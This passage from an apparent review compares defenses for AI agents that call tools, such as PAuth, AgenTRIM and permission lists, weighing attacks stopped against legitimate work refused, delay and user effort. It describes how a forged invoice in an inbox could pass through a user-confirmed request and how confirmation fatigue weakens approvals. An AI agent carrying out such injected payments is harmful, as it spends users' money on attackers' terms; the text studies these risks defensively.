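As originally worded, 29 of the 100 tasks left out details or referred to a file or message for them. PAuth then prompted the user to approve a call. This is inconvenient but safe, because the service can detect that information is missing.

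A request that seems complete but has two meanings is more dangerous. Suppose the user writes "Pay my Citi bill from Chase" and means the $35 minimum payment, but the full balance is $1,200. If Chase's model interprets "bill" as the full balance, PAuth will allow a $1,200 payment. An agent that makes the same mistake will send the $1,200, and Chase will have no reason to ask which amount the user meant.

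Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will rarely let a wrong call through, because the faulty rule would have to match the call by coincidence. This is convincing for random errors but less so for ambiguous wording, because two models can easily choose the same plausible reading. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

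An attacker could also interfere at that confirmation step. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in their inbox. The details aren't available to the services in advance, so PAuth would flag the payments. To avoid this, the agent can read the inbox first and propose a more specific request that lists 12 invoices with their amounts and recipients. If one invoice is forged and the user signs without noticing, PAuth will authorize all 12 payments, enforcing the forged invoice's amount and recipient as precisely as the others.

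PAuth therefore relies on users to review each request carefully. They have less to check than if they approved every call, but the study did not test whether they notice a false entry. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93 percent of its permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, but some may reflect confirmation fatigue.

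PAuth also suits payments better than creative work. No service can predict the text of a bug fix from the request for it, so a code host using PAuth would have to ask the developer to approve the change. For a public repository, that review may be worthwhile anyway.

A person can also define the permissions for each task. For the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, which the model could not extend. Text from a stranger cannot widen such a list. This would suit a routine job, such as the daily sales report, better than requests that vary.

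### Comparing the results

The number of attacks a system stops means little without its effect on legitimate work, because a system that refuses every call stops every attack. Delay and the demands on users also matter, and no study covered all four measures.

| Design | Attacks or risky choices stopped | Legitimate work refused | Delay | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and instruction | Early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 2.9% on Qwen3.5-397B, but the study included no attacks | Nothing refused, though tasks completed fell from 96.0% to 90.4% on the same model | Not reported | No approvals needed |
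| Elastic budget | Simulation only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| AgenTRIM | Attack success fell from 24.3% to 2.3% | No refusal rate, but the agent completed more tasks overall | About 1.8 times as long | No approvals needed |
| PAuth | All 634 wrong calls | None of 100 clearly worded tasks, but 29 of the 100 original versions needed approval | Not reported | The user must review each request, but the study included no users |

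PAuth's perfect score does not show that it is safer than AgenTRIM, because the two were tested differently. AgenTRIM's test used attacks that had to mislead a model, and about three-quarters of them failed even without AgenTRIM. PAuth's test used calls that the researchers had already made wrong. AgenTRIM's attacks also came from an existing benchmark, whereas a real attacker could study AgenTRIM and adapt. By the standard Willison applied to guardrail products, even AgenTRIM's 2.3 percent attack success rate is too high for an agent with access to valuable data.

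PAuth could save users considerable effort. At least 44 of the 100 tasks needed three or more calls, and 26 of those needed five or more. If every task needed at least one call, a user who approved each call would have to make at least 240 decisions:

(26 × 5) + (18 × 3) + (56 × 1) = 240

With PAuth, the user would review 100 requests and answer questions about 29 of them, or no questions if the requests were clear. Each review would take longer than a click, but the researchers did not time it.

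PAuth also has drawbacks that the table does not show. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. Each service also sees the full request, so if a user asks an agent to pay a medical bill and move a meeting, the calendar service could learn about the bill. Services would also have to adopt PAuth. For those that don't, the researchers suggest a trusted proxy that checks the calls and holds the OAuth tokens, but that would concentrate many credentials in one place again.

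AgenTRIM is easier to adopt because an operator can add it without changing the services an agent uses. But its effectiveness depends on how accurately it labels risky tools, and the right labels vary by organization. A hospital, for example, should treat reading a patient's record as high-risk. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that mistakes in such policies can create new weaknesses or break legitimate functions.

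An operator can check for both kinds of mistake before turning a limit on. Parkinson and colleagues suggest choosing settings for their budget by replaying records of ordinary tasks and of attacks. The same method would work for AgenTRIM's labels or a list of permitted actions. A company that replayed a month of its agents' work could count the legitimate calls each limit would have refused, a count the published studies mostly leave out.
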